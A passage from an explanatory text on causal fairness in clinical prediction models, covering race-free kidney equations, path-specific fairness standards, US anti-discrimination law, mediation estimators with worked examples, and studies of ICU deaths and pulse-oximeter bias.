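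The definition of a disease can change too. The World Heart Federation says that under the 2026 definition, heart attacks caused by a tear in the wall of a heart artery or by a spasm of the artery count as primary heart attacks. Both causes are more common in women. A model trained on older records may have learned from diagnoses that classified these patients differently, and the effect of sex on the outcome may change when hospitals adopt the new definition.

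### Removing race from kidney function equations

Doctors use creatinine, age and sex to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race, which removes the direct pathway from race to the estimate.

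The multiplier affected who could get a transplant. American patients who are not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their estimate falls to 20 millilitres per minute. If a Black patient's creatinine, age and sex gave an estimate of 18, the multiplier raised it to 20.9, and he could not start building up time until his kidneys got worse. In 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct past waiting times. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 Black patients had been credited with an average of two years of waiting time.

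The new equation is not more accurate for everyone. Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function.

| Median error, ml per minute | Black patients | Other patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2021 equation, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.5 |

The typical error for Black patients is about as large as before but in the opposite direction, and the difference in typical error between Black patients and others has more than doubled. Race no longer directly affects the estimate, but the same estimate now corresponds to better kidney function in Black patients than in others.

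Supporters of the change can answer that the direction of the error matters. An estimate that is too high delays a transplant, and the old equation gave such estimates for a group that already had worse access to transplants. They also object to applying one multiplier to everyone a clinic records as Black. Ladin and colleagues list broader harms of using race in prediction: it conflicts with the principle that institutions should not classify people by race, it can encourage the belief that races are biologically distinct, and it may damage patients' trust, although they know of no direct evidence of the last harm.

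Critics can reply that kidney estimates guide many other decisions. If an estimate is too low, a doctor may reduce the dose of a needed drug or turn down a healthy kidney donor. For drug doses, an error in either direction can do harm, so accuracy matters more than it does for a place on a waiting list. Ladin and colleagues also complain that developers who removed race from medical calculators have not always shown how well the new versions perform in each racial group.

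Better measurement avoids part of the dispute. Inker and colleagues found that an equation without race that used both creatinine and cystatin C, another blood marker, was more accurate than the new creatinine equation, and that its errors differed less between Black patients and others. As with diabetes, measuring the disease more directly reduces the need to use race as a proxy.

### Three standards for an effect

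After a hospital decides whether a pathway is acceptable, it still has to decide how large the effect along it may be. Earlier work on path-specific fairness required effects along unfair pathways to be zero but set no limit on the others. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, argue that an acceptable pathway should have the same effect on the prediction as on the actual outcome. For example, if the direct effect of sex is considered acceptable and raises the rate of a disease by 4 percentage points, it should also raise the average score by 4 percentage points.

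The rule links two group measures that usually conflict. It leads to demographic parity if no pathway is acceptable, and to calibration within groups if every pathway is. A model achieves this calibration anyway if it learns the true probabilities. Most clinical models would fall between these two cases.

In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) extend the rule to yes-or-no flags, because a threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a much larger difference in flags. They write the flag as Ŷ = S + M, where S is the score between 0 and 1 and M is the amount the threshold adds or subtracts. A patient with a score of 0.3 and no flag (Ŷ = 0) has M = −0.3. For each pathway, the hospital chooses one of three standards.

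| Standard | Effect on the score S | Effect on M | Effect on the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway not acceptable | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| "Weak" necessity | Same as on the outcome | Zero | Same as on the outcome |
| "Strong" necessity | Same as on the outcome | Any size | May be larger or smaller than on the outcome |

The names are easy to misread because "strong" necessity is the most permissive standard. It suits cases where the hospital accepts both the pathway and any effect the threshold has on it.

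The standards work well when the recorded outcome is accurate. When it is biased, "same as on the outcome" requires the score to reproduce the errors in the records. In the invented example in which clinicians missed a fifth of Black patients' cases, the correct direct effect was 9 points and the recorded effect was 4, so a score with the correct effect would fail every standard. In the lupus case, the recorded direct effect of sex reflects mostly disease and partly error, so the right effect is probably somewhat smaller than the recorded one but well above zero. A hospital could instead adopt a tolerated range, as Nabi and Shpitser proposed, but it would need outside evidence to set the limits.

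Someone also has to decide which pathways are acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate their method with the Florida reoffending scores and imagine that a court has already ruled on this, but hospitals rarely have such a ruling. Where principles of fairness conflict, Ladin and colleagues recommend a fair procedure in which the hospital involves the people affected, explains its reasons, stays open to revision and lets patients appeal.

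### How far business necessity applies to medicine

The term "necessity" comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of a trait such as race, and disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a group. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing business necessity, for example that a lifting test is relevant to a job that involves lifting. Plečko and Bareinboim associate disparate treatment with direct effects.

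A heart-attack model may use blood pressure, just as a builder may use a lifting test when hiring, because each is relevant to its purpose, even if it affects men and women differently. But the lifting test is justified by the employer's needs, while the use of blood pressure is justified by the patient's. Predicted cost may be highly relevant to a hospital's finances, but that wouldn't justify giving less care to patients on whom the health system has spent too little.

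The law on direct effects fits medicine less well. Title VII does not accept business necessity as a defence for intentional discrimination, but Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure lets a user declare any pathway acceptable, including the direct one. Medicine needs that option at least for sex, as lupus shows. Medicine also differs from hiring because all applicants want the job, but not all patients benefit from a higher score. For example, a man whose risk of prostate cancer is overestimated may have a biopsy he didn't need.

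### What Section 1557 requires

The American law that applies most directly to clinical models is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. As Ladin and colleagues describe, the government moved in 2022 to make hospitals and clinicians liable for discriminatory "decisions made in reliance on clinical algorithms".

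The Department of Health and Human Services issued the final rule in May 2024. It applies to "patient care decision support tools", which include machine-learning models and simple paper scores, and generally bans discrimination through their use. From May 2025, it also requires hospitals and other providers to make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

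The rule does not forbid these inputs or prescribe a fairness measure or causal analysis. A hospital can use separate troponin limits for men and women if it can justify them. The duty to search for tools covers only those that use a protected trait as an input, so it concerns direct effects. A model that leaves out race but relies on predicted costs falls outside that duty, although the general ban still applies.

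In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which may weaken enforcement against indirect effects. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. Neither the order nor the ruling repealed the rule's duties on decision tools. The department can still amend those duties, so a hospital should check the current text of section 92.210 before relying on it.

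## Estimating the effects from patient records

Before a hospital can decide whether an effect is too large, someone has to estimate it. Two of the averages in the definitions, E[Y(x0)] and E[Y(x1)], only need an adjustment for confounders: the analyst takes, say, the women's diagnosis rate at each age and averages it over the ages of all patients. The nested average E[Y(x1, W(x0))] takes more work. Under the assumptions described earlier, it equals

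Σz P(z) · Σw E[Y | x1, w, z] · P(w | x0, z).

In words, the analyst applies the men's outcomes to the women's records at each value of the confounders, then averages over all patients.

### A calculation by hand

Here are invented records of 2,000 patients. Y is a recorded diagnosis of heart attack, the only mediator is typical chest pain, and the only confounder is age.

| | Women | Diagnosed | Men | Diagnosed |
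|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, no typical chest pain | 420 | 5% | 200 | 10% |
| Under 65, typical chest pain | 180 | 25% | 200 | 40% |
| 65 or over, no typical chest pain | 200 | 10% | 180 | 20% |
| 65 or over, typical chest pain | 200 | 40% | 420 | 60% |

Typical chest pain is on record for 30% of the younger women and 50% of the older women. Combining these shares with the men's diagnosis rates gives:

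- Under 65: 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.19
- 65 or over: 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.40

Half of all patients are under 65, so the nested average is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.295. The same kind of calculation gives E[Y(x0)] = 0.18 and E[Y(x1)] = 0.365. The direct effect is therefore 11.5 percentage points and the indirect effect 7 points. The observed gap is 22.2 points, so the other 3.7 are spurious. An analyst who ignored age would split the whole gap into a direct effect of 12.9 points and an indirect effect of 9.3.

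This works because the table has only four kinds of record for each sex. With 20 yes-or-no entries there would be more than a million kinds, and most would match one patient or none. The analyst would then need statistical models to make estimates for the kinds with too few patients.

### Regression and weighting

Outcome regression follows the formula directly. The analyst uses the men's records to fit a model that predicts the diagnosis from symptoms and age, then applies it to the women's records. The analyst then fits a second model of how these predictions vary with age among the women, and averages its output over the ages of all patients. If either model is wrong, the estimate is generally wrong too. The first model is most likely to fail for women whose records resemble few men's, because it has to extrapolate for them.

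Weighting needs no model of the outcome. The analyst uses the men's actual diagnoses, but counts some men more than others, so that the men as a group have the age mix of all patients and the symptoms of women of the same age. Each man gets the weight

ω(w, z) = [1 / P(x1 | z)] · [P(w | x0, z) / P(w | x1, z)].

Men make up 40% of the patients under 65. In this age group, 70% of women and 50% of men have no typical chest pain. Each of the 200 younger men without typical chest pain therefore gets a weight of (1/0.4) × (0.7/0.5) = 3.5, so together they count as 700 patients. The other three groups of men count as 300, 500 and 500, which brings the total to 2,000. The weighted number of diagnoses is 70 + 120 + 100 + 300 = 590, and 590/2,000 is again 0.295.

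With hundreds of mediators, nobody can reliably estimate how common each complete record is. Nguyen, Ogburn and colleagues (2021), in *Causal mediation analysis*, describe a way round this that uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the weight as

ω(w, z) = [P(x0 | w, z) / P(x1 | w, z)] · [1 / P(x0 | z)].

Now the analyst only has to predict a patient's sex from the record, which is an ordinary prediction problem. For the men in the example, the weight is (420/200) × (1/0.6) = 3.5, as before.

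Nguyen and colleagues also show how to check the weights. The analyst weights the women by 1/P(x0 | z), so that they too have the age mix of all patients, and compares them with the weighted men. Each combination of age and symptoms should be equally common in both groups. In the example, the four combinations contain 700, 300, 500 and 500 weighted women, and the same numbers of weighted men. This check can reveal bad weights but not a confounder missing from the records.

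Weighting becomes unstable when a patient's sex can be predicted almost perfectly from the record. If the predicted probability that a man is a woman is 99.9%, and half of the patients his age are women, he counts as about 2,000 patients. The estimate may then depend heavily on whether he had a diagnosis.

A third method combines the first two by applying the men's outcome model to the women's records, as regression does, and correcting the women's age mix with weights. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser point out in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) that all three methods give the same answer in a small table like the one above, where the models need no simplifying assumptions. In larger problems, each method depends on two of three models: one for the outcome, one for the mediators and one for the attribute given the confounders.

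Their reanalysis covered a trial that offered job-search workshops to some of 1,801 unemployed people. It estimated how much the workshops reduced symptoms of depression other than by raising confidence in job-hunting. Regression and the mixed method both gave a direct effect of −0.031, but weighting gave +0.028. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser suspect that weighting relied on a poor model of the mediator, which assumed that confidence scores followed a bell curve. The standard errors were large enough that chance could also explain the difference.

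### The doubly robust formula

A doubly robust estimator combines regression and weighting so that one can correct the other. Write μ(w, z) for the predicted outcome of a man with symptoms w and age z, and η(z) for the estimated average of μ among women of age z. The estimate of the nested average is the mean, over all patients, of

1[X = x1] · ω(W, Z) · (Y − μ(W, Z)) + 1[X = x0] / P(x0 | Z) · (μ(W, Z) − η(Z)) + η(Z),

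where 1[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. From right to left, the terms do the following:

- η(Z) is the estimate from outcome regression.
- The middle term uses the women's records to correct η if it misstates the average of μ at some age.
- The first term uses the men's actual diagnoses to correct μ. The weights make the men resemble the records to which the analyst applied μ.

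Suppose the outcome model omits age and predicts 10% for every man without typical chest pain and 40% for every man with it. These predictions are correct for younger men but too low for older men. Outcome regression then gives 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.22 instead of 0.295. In the first term, the older men without typical chest pain count as 500 patients, and their diagnosis rate is 0.10 above the prediction. Those with typical chest pain also count as 500, and their rate is 0.20 above it. The correction is (50 + 100)/2,000 = 0.075, which raises the estimate to 0.295.

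If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the men's diagnoses average out to the model's predictions at each combination of age and symptoms, so the first term is close to zero whatever weights the analyst uses. If both are wrong, the estimate may not be accurate.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser call their version "triply robust" because it needs only two of the three models to be right, and the analyst doesn't have to know which two. They tested it on 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 people each, making one model wrong at a time. The table gives the average error in the natural direct effect, for an outcome whose random noise had a standard deviation of 1.

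| Wrong model | Regression | Mixed method | Weighting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | −0.484 | −0.484 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Mediator | 0.136 | −0.008 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| Attribute | 0.001 | −0.024 | −0.054 | 0.001 |

The wrong outcome model left out the interaction between the attribute and the mediator. This mistake is easy to make with clinical data because a standard regression includes no interaction unless the analyst adds one.

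The combination also helps when every model is slightly wrong, as is usual with machine learning. Zhang and colleagues show that the bias depends on the errors in the regressions multiplied by the errors in the weights. If each is off by about 10%, the product is about 1%. Flexible models whose errors shrink slowly as the data grow can therefore still give an accurate estimate of the effect.

### Sample splitting, clipping and self-normalisation

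A flexible model partly memorises the patients used to fit it, so its predictions are more accurate for them than for new patients. The differences Y − μ are then too small, and the first term corrects too little. Sample splitting avoids this. Zhang and colleagues divide the patients into five parts, fit the models on four and compute the formula on the fifth. They repeat this for each part and average the five results.

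Extreme weights are a more serious problem. In another of Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser's simulations, the true average was a little over 210. The attribute model used slightly distorted versions of the confounders and produced probabilities as low as 5.5 × 10⁻³³. With 1,000 people per sample, the combined estimator had an average error of 1,909, although it should have been accurate with only that model wrong. Outcome regression, whose two models were right, had an average error of 0.03.

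One remedy is clipping, which moves any estimated probability outside a chosen range to the nearest limit. Zhang and colleagues use a range of 0.0001 to 0.9999. This is loose, since it still allows a weight of about 10,000, and their Boston data contain only 4,897 admissions. A narrower range would make the estimate more stable but would bias it by giving too little weight to the patients who best represent the other group's records.

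Another remedy is self-normalisation. The correct weights average 1 over the whole sample, counting patients outside the weighted group as 0. In the heart-attack example, the men's weights add up to 2,000, the number of patients. If errors in the estimated probabilities raised the total to 2,600, every correction based on those weights would be 30% too large. Self-normalisation divides each weight by the average, here 1.3, which brings the total back to 2,000 but can't correct weights that are wrong relative to one another.

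Zhang and colleagues tested self-normalisation on two kinds of data with known effects. They generated the first from simple equations with random coefficients. For the second, which they call semi-synthetic, they trained models on real intensive-care records and used the models to simulate new patients. With 1,000 to 32,000 patients, self-normalised estimates varied much less than estimates without self-normalisation. They attribute the difference to small samples, where the average weight differs most from 1.

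They also report errors for the effect of race through oximeter readings alone, which is harder to estimate and is the effect that interests them. The errors are averages over 100 datasets of 32,000 patients, with standard errors after the ± sign.

| Simulated data | True effect | Error without self-normalisation | Error with self-normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple equations | −0.163 | 0.006 ± 0.008 | 0.006 ± 0.006 |
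| Based on American hospitals (eICU) | 0.000 | 0.018 ± 0.020 | 0.003 ± 0.007 |
| Based on one Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV) | 0.001 | 0.025 ± 0.176 | 0.004 ± 0.004 |

Self-normalisation hardly matters for the simple equations, but for the Boston-based data it cuts the standard error from 0.176 to 0.004. The remaining errors of 0.003 and 0.004 are still about as large as the effects on ventilation rates that Zhang and colleagues report for real patients.

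Outcome regression did about as well on the semi-synthetic data, with errors of 0.004 and −0.001. It did worse on the simple equations, where it was off by 15%, and its confidence intervals were too narrow. Its good results on the semi-synthetic data may also be partly due to the test's design. The same kind of model, an ensemble of decision trees, generated the patient data and estimated the effects, which made estimation easier than it would be with real patients.

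Small groups make the effects harder to estimate. The Boston data include around 4,000 White patients but only about 400 Black patients, and estimating the nested average requires outcomes from those 400 across the whole range of records found among the 4,000. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the smaller group's share of the semi-synthetic data from 50% to 10%, the relative errors rose by only a few percentage points. But each of those datasets had 32,000 patients, so even the smallest group had about 3,200.

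Another solution, used by Nguyen and colleagues, is to fit the outcome models to the weighted patients and average the predictions, instead of adding weighted corrections. With ordinary linear or logistic regression, this gives the same kind of protection against a wrong model, and logistic predictions stay between 0 and 1. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser tried a similar change in the simulation with the tiny probabilities, and the average error fell from 1,909 to about 0.04.

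### Hundreds of mediators

Zhang and colleagues' simulations with simple equations had 13 mediators, whereas the records that Kashyap and colleagues analyse have 768 or 1,570. To test how accurate a doubly robust estimator is with so many mediators, Kashyap and colleagues simulated patients from the Standard Fairness Model, using a separate neural network for each arrow in its causal diagram, and compared the estimates with the true effects.

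With 750 mediators and 10,000 patients, the average error was 79% of the true direct effect and 124% of the true indirect effect. An error above 100% means the estimate has the wrong sign or is more than double the true value. With 100,000 patients, the errors were still 32% and 53%. The spurious effect was easier to estimate, with errors of about 12% and 1% at the two sample sizes, because it doesn't involve the mediators.

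Kashyap and colleagues then tried reducing the number of mediators before estimating the effects. They compared several methods:

- keeping the mediators that differ most between the two groups
- keeping those that best predict the outcome
- compressing all of them into a smaller set of numbers with a neural network

Keeping the mediators that best predicted the outcome generally worked well compared with the alternatives. The most successful version, permutation importance, shuffles the values of one mediator at a time among the patients and measures how much worse the outcome model's predictions become.

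Selecting mediators this way helps avoid extreme weights. A past pregnancy almost proves that a patient is a woman, so including it produces such weights. If it adds no further information about the patient's risk of lupus, for example, it carries none of the indirect effect and the analyst can safely drop it. Selecting the mediators that differ most between men and women would keep entries like this.

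The table shows the average errors, as percentages of the true effect, with all the mediators and with the 20% that best predicted the outcome.

| Mediators | Patients | NDE, all | NDE, best 20% | NIE, all | NIE, best 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 10,000 | 79 | 46 | 124 | 78 |
| 750 | 100,000 | 32 | 11 | 53 | 18 |
| 1,250 | 10,000 | 43 | 24 | 121 | 65 |
| 1,250 | 50,000 | 22 | 44 | 40 | 94 |
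| 1,250 | 100,000 | 10 | 32 | 30 | 93 |
| 1,750 | 100,000 | 26 | 7 | 51 | 12 |

Selection helps a great deal with 750 and 1,750 mediators, but with 1,250 mediators and at least 50,000 patients it makes the errors two to three times as large. In those cases, the error in the indirect effect stays near 90% regardless of the number of patients, which suggests systematic bias rather than chance. The selection may have discarded mediators that carry much of the indirect effect, and their influence would then count as direct. A discarded variable that influences both a remaining mediator and the outcome would also become a hidden common cause.

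An analyst with real data can't check which of these cases applies. Kashyap and colleagues used permutation importance for heart attack, lupus and diabetes, with 768 mediators, close to the 750 in the favourable case. For schizophrenia, with 1,570 mediators, they used a related method designed for data that change over time, so the simulations are weaker evidence for that estimate.

The direct and indirect effects estimated from the real diagnoses are small. They range in size from 0.002 to 0.018, or 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, except for the indirect effect for lupus, which was zero to three decimal places. For diabetes, where the direct effect was 0.014, the 11% error would put the estimate off by less than 0.2 points, and the 32% error for the full set of mediators would put it off by about 0.4 points. But these percentages apply only if the real effects are about as large as the simulated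 ones, because the same amount of random noise is a larger share of a smaller effect.

Suppose researchers could assign sex at random to 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and about 5% of each group received the diagnosis. The difference between the two rates would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so an effect of 0.2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, even without any mediators or confounders. The standard error is smaller for rarer diagnoses such as lupus, but detecting an effect of this size still requires a very large number of patients.

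### What a confidence interval leaves out

Kashyap et al. and Zhang et al. both use the bootstrap to show how uncertain their estimates are. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the patients, with replacement, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. The analyst repeats the whole analysis on hundreds of such samples and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

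Kashyap and colleagues estimate the direct effect of race on diabetes diagnoses at 0.014, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.016. The interval excludes zero, but the estimate lies close to its upper end. This suggests that most of the resamples gave a smaller effect than the original data, so the estimate may be too high or the method may behave differently on resampled data. One possible cause is that resampling duplicates patients. If an analyst resamples before splitting the data, copies of the same patient can end up in both the part used to fit the models and the part used to evaluate them, which splitting is meant to prevent.

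A bootstrap interval reflects uncertainty only from the steps that the analyst repeats in each resample. If the analyst selects the best 20% of mediators once and keeps them for every resample, the interval does not account for the chance that another sample would have led to a different selection. Resampling also does not reveal a bias that affects every resample in the same way, such as the bias from strict clipping.

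The interval also doesn't account for errors in the causal graph. In the earlier example of the missing heart scan, the true indirect effect was zero, but a bootstrap with a million patients would give a very narrow interval around 8 percentage points.

### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

For this reason, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser consider it crucial to add a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the estimate would change if a hidden cause of a given strength linked the mediator and the outcome. They describe the hidden cause by its consequence:

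t(x, w, z) = E[Y(x1, w) | X = x, W = w, Z = z] − E[Y(x1, w) | X = x, W ≠ w, Z = z].

When w is typical chest pain, t measures how much diagnosis rates would differ between patients who have it and patients of the same sex and age who don't, if all of them were men with typical chest pain. If the records contain every common cause, t is zero. If patients with typical chest pain are sicker in ways the records don't show, t is positive.

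For a chosen t, the analyst replaces the men's rate μ(w, z) in the formula for the nested average with

μ(w, z) − t(x1, w, z) · P(W ≠ w | x1, z) + t(x0, w, z) · P(W ≠ w | x0, z).

Suppose that in the table of 2,000 patients, those with typical chest pain are sicker by enough to raise their diagnosis rate by 10 percentage points, whatever their sex and age. Of the older patients, 30% of men and 50% of women have no typical chest pain. The rate for older men with typical chest pain therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.60 − 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.62. It rises because typical chest pain is less common in women, so the women who have it are more strongly selected for severe illness than the men who have it. The other three rates and the nested average also rise by 2 percentage points.

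| Hidden difference in severity | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 points | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| 20 points | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| 35 points | 18.5 | 0.0 |

We can't tell from the data which row is right, but a cardiologist may be able to rule some of them out. The indirect effect would be zero only if the hidden difference were 35 points. That is the entire average difference in diagnosis rates between men with and without typical chest pain, so chest pain would have to have no effect on the diagnosis. A hidden difference of 10 points is more plausible, and it would still leave an indirect effect of 5 points.

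Analysts who don't want to guess the strength of a hidden cause can compute bounds instead. Nguyen and colleagues describe these as the range of effects compatible with only the assumptions the analyst is willing to make. The range can be too wide to be useful. In the earlier chest-pain example, the direct effect could lie anywhere between −22 and 38 points if we don't assume cross-world independence.

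Sensitivity analysis is hardest to use when there are many mediators. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser's method requires mediators that take a limited number of values and a correct model of how common each value is. Chest pain meets the first condition, but the 768 numbers used to summarise a patient's history do not, and no clinician could say how large t might be for any one of them. An analyst can run a separate analysis with a few named mediators, such as chest pain and a troponin result, for which a clinician can suggest plausible values of t.

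## Reading an estimated effect: three studies of patient data

An estimated direct effect of race can come from discrimination, a missing variable, or how patients were selected into the data. Three studies of American and Australian patients show how hard it is to tell these causes apart. They analyse deaths, treatment and spending rather than a model's predictions, but a model trained on the same records would learn the same differences.

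### Deaths in intensive care

Plečko and colleagues compared how often patients died in hospital after entering intensive care. Their Australian data cover 1,035,890 patients in 181 hospitals between 2018 and 2024, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous. Their American data cover 38,844 patients at the Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, of whom 4,640 were Black and the rest White.

In Australia, 7.9% of Indigenous patients died, compared with 7.5% of other patients. In Boston, 6.9% of Black patients died, compared with 7.7% of White patients. On these figures alone, minority patients did slightly worse in Australia and slightly better in Boston.

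The researchers then split each gap. The confounders were age and sex and, for Australia, the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. The mediators were chronic illness, the reason for admission, whether the admission was planned, and how ill the patient was. The table shows the majority group's death rate minus the minority group's, so a positive number means the majority group had a higher death rate.

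| Percentage points | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious effect | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect effect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct effect | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Observed gap | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Each effect has the same sign in both countries. The observed gaps point in opposite directions only because the effects differ in size.

The spurious effect comes mainly from age. Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger than other Australian patients, and Black patients in Boston were 6.3 years younger than White patients. Indigenous patients also lived in poorer areas, which raises the risk of death, but the effect of their younger age was larger.

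The indirect effect raises minority patients' risk of death. In Australia, 69% of Indigenous patients entered intensive care for a medical reason rather than surgery, compared with 45% of others. In Boston the figures were 75% and 60%. Minority patients' admissions were also more often unplanned, and both medical and unplanned admissions carry a higher risk of death. Their chronic health was worse too. At the same age, Indigenous patients were more severely ill than other Australians, but in Boston the groups did not clearly differ in severity.

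The direct effect is surprising because, among patients with the same age, diagnosis and recorded severity, those from the minority group were less likely to die. The estimates held up when the researchers removed the patients with the most extreme weights, and when they filled in the missing Indigenous status of 5.4% of Australian patients. However, the direct and indirect effects interact in both countries, so the split between them would differ somewhat if the majority group were the baseline.

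Plečko and colleagues think that what happens before patients reach intensive care explains the direct effects in both countries. Equating direct effects with discrimination would instead imply that intensive care units in both countries favour minority patients.

### Why minority patients seem protected

They hypothesize that minority patients have worse access to primary care, so illnesses that a family doctor could have treated lead to intensive care. These cases are less dangerous than those that reach intensive care despite good primary care, and they lower the minority group's death rate.

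In an invented example, two groups of equal size each have 100 people with severe pneumonia and 300 with a milder form. Every severe case reaches intensive care. Family doctors keep 250 of the majority group's milder cases out of intensive care, but only 100 of the minority group's.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases in intensive care (20% die) | 100 | 100 |
| Milder cases in intensive care (2% die) | 50 | 200 |
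| Deaths | 21 | 24 |
| Death rate in intensive care | 14% | 8% |

More people die in the minority group, but its death rate in intensive care is 6 percentage points lower than the majority group's. If the records don't include how severe each case was, the entire difference counts as a direct effect.

Statisticians call this selection. The data contain only people who reached intensive care, and both race and severity affect who does. Race is therefore associated with severity among these patients, even though the two groups had the same illnesses to begin with. Worse treatment could also go unnoticed, because the minority group would still appear protected if poor care in the unit raised its death rate from 8% to 10%.

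The Australian register receives data from 98% of the country's intensive care units, so the researchers could compare admissions with census figures. After adjustment for age, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, and 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. The protective direct effect appeared among medical admissions but not surgical ones. Across 12 combinations of age group and admission type, the correlation between the excess risk of admission and the protective effect was 0.45 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.68).

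Minority patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care. This tendency was strongest in the combinations of age and admission type where the protective effect was strongest, with correlations of 0.74 in Australia and 0.81 in Boston. Patients who still lack a family doctor after leaving hospital might well come back.

This evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The researchers had no figures on how common each disease is. If Indigenous people get both mild and severe pneumonia more often, their admissions rise without the mix of cases becoming milder. The readmission analysis has its own selection problem because it covers only survivors. Anything that helps frail minority patients survive also leaves more frail patients who may be readmitted. The hypothesis also requires the severity scores to miss something, because Indigenous patients' scores indicated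 more severe illness.

Plečko and colleagues give reasonable but inconclusive arguments against two rival explanations. They doubt that the cause is biological, since a biological advantage would probably also appear in surgical patients, and Indigenous Australians and Black Americans have very different ancestry. They also doubt that unmeasured poverty is responsible. Poverty raises the risk of death, so adjusting for it should make minority patients look even more protected.

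Measurement error is a harder explanation to dismiss, because the severity score used in Boston includes creatinine, which in the kidney studies was higher on average in Black patients than in others with the same kidney function. The score could therefore overstate how ill some Black patients are, which would make their survival look better than expected.

The outcome also counts only deaths in hospital, so a patient who goes home and dies a week later counts as a survivor. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) extends the method to survival times. The extended method decomposes the difference between groups in the share of patients still alive at each point after admission, which can show whether an early advantage lasts.

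Plečko and colleagues conclude that the sign of an effect cannot show whether a group suffers discrimination. They apply this to the spurious effect as well, noting that minority patients may enter intensive care younger because chronic disease or poor access to care affects them earlier. In response, they mapped where Indigenous people are unusually likely to need intensive care, which may indicate inadequate primary care. In some parts of Western Australia, Indigenous people were four times as likely as others to enter intensive care, and in parts of the outback they were up to ten times as likely.

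### Pulse oximeters and ventilation

A hospital might want to know about one suspected source of bias rather than everything that remains unexplained. Zhang and colleagues studied the pulse oximeter, which tends to overestimate blood oxygen in patients with dark skin. The danger is hidden hypoxemia, in which the oximeter shows a saturation above 88% but an arterial blood sample shows less than 88%. A clinician who trusts the oximeter may then give oxygen or start ventilation too late.

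Write V for the oxygen measurements and W for other measurements taken after admission, such as breathing rate and blood tests. With White patients as x0 and Black patients as x1, the effect through oximetry alone is

E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x1, W(x1), V(x0, W(x1)))].

Zhang and colleagues use "V-specific direct effect" for the effect of changing only the oxygen measurements, from those of a White patient to those of a Black patient, while everything else stays as it would be for a Black patient. This is part of the indirect effect, but "direct" here refers to the arrow from race to the oxygen measurements.

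V contains the oximeter reading, the arterial value and the difference between them. The effect therefore includes both the device's error and any real difference in blood oxygen between Black and White patients whose other measurements match.

The researchers used admissions of at least 24 hours from hospitals across the United States (the eICU database) and from the Boston hospital. They estimated the effects using the doubly robust estimator with self-normalised weights. Positive numbers mean more or longer ventilation for Black patients, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

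| | Hospitals across the US | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 37,222 | 4,897 |
| Effect on ventilation rate, percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Effect on duration, hours | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

The effect on the ventilation rate is two to five fewer Black patients ventilated per 1,000. A reduction is what one would expect if falsely high readings reassure clinicians, but this one is no larger than the estimator's typical error in simulations. Zhang and colleagues call it negligible and suggest that clinicians may rely on other information when deciding whether to ventilate.

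The effect on ventilation duration is larger but harder to interpret. The oxygen measurements were taken before ventilation began, so they don't include the readings that help clinicians decide when to remove the tube. Misleading readings may delay ventilation, so that patients are sicker when it starts. For Boston, the researchers mention reported racial differences in end-of-life care, which could lengthen ventilation for reasons unrelated to the oximeter. Duration can also be measured only for patients who receive ventilation, and race may influence who receives it.

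Breaking the results down by oxygen reading gives mixed support to the idea that device error is responsible. In both datasets, Black patients were ventilated longer when the oximeter showed 90–95% and read 10 to 20 points above the arterial value, a sign of hidden hypoxemia. But they were also ventilated longer when it showed 80–90% and read 10 to 20 points too low, which the device's known bias does not explain. Some of these subgroups are small.

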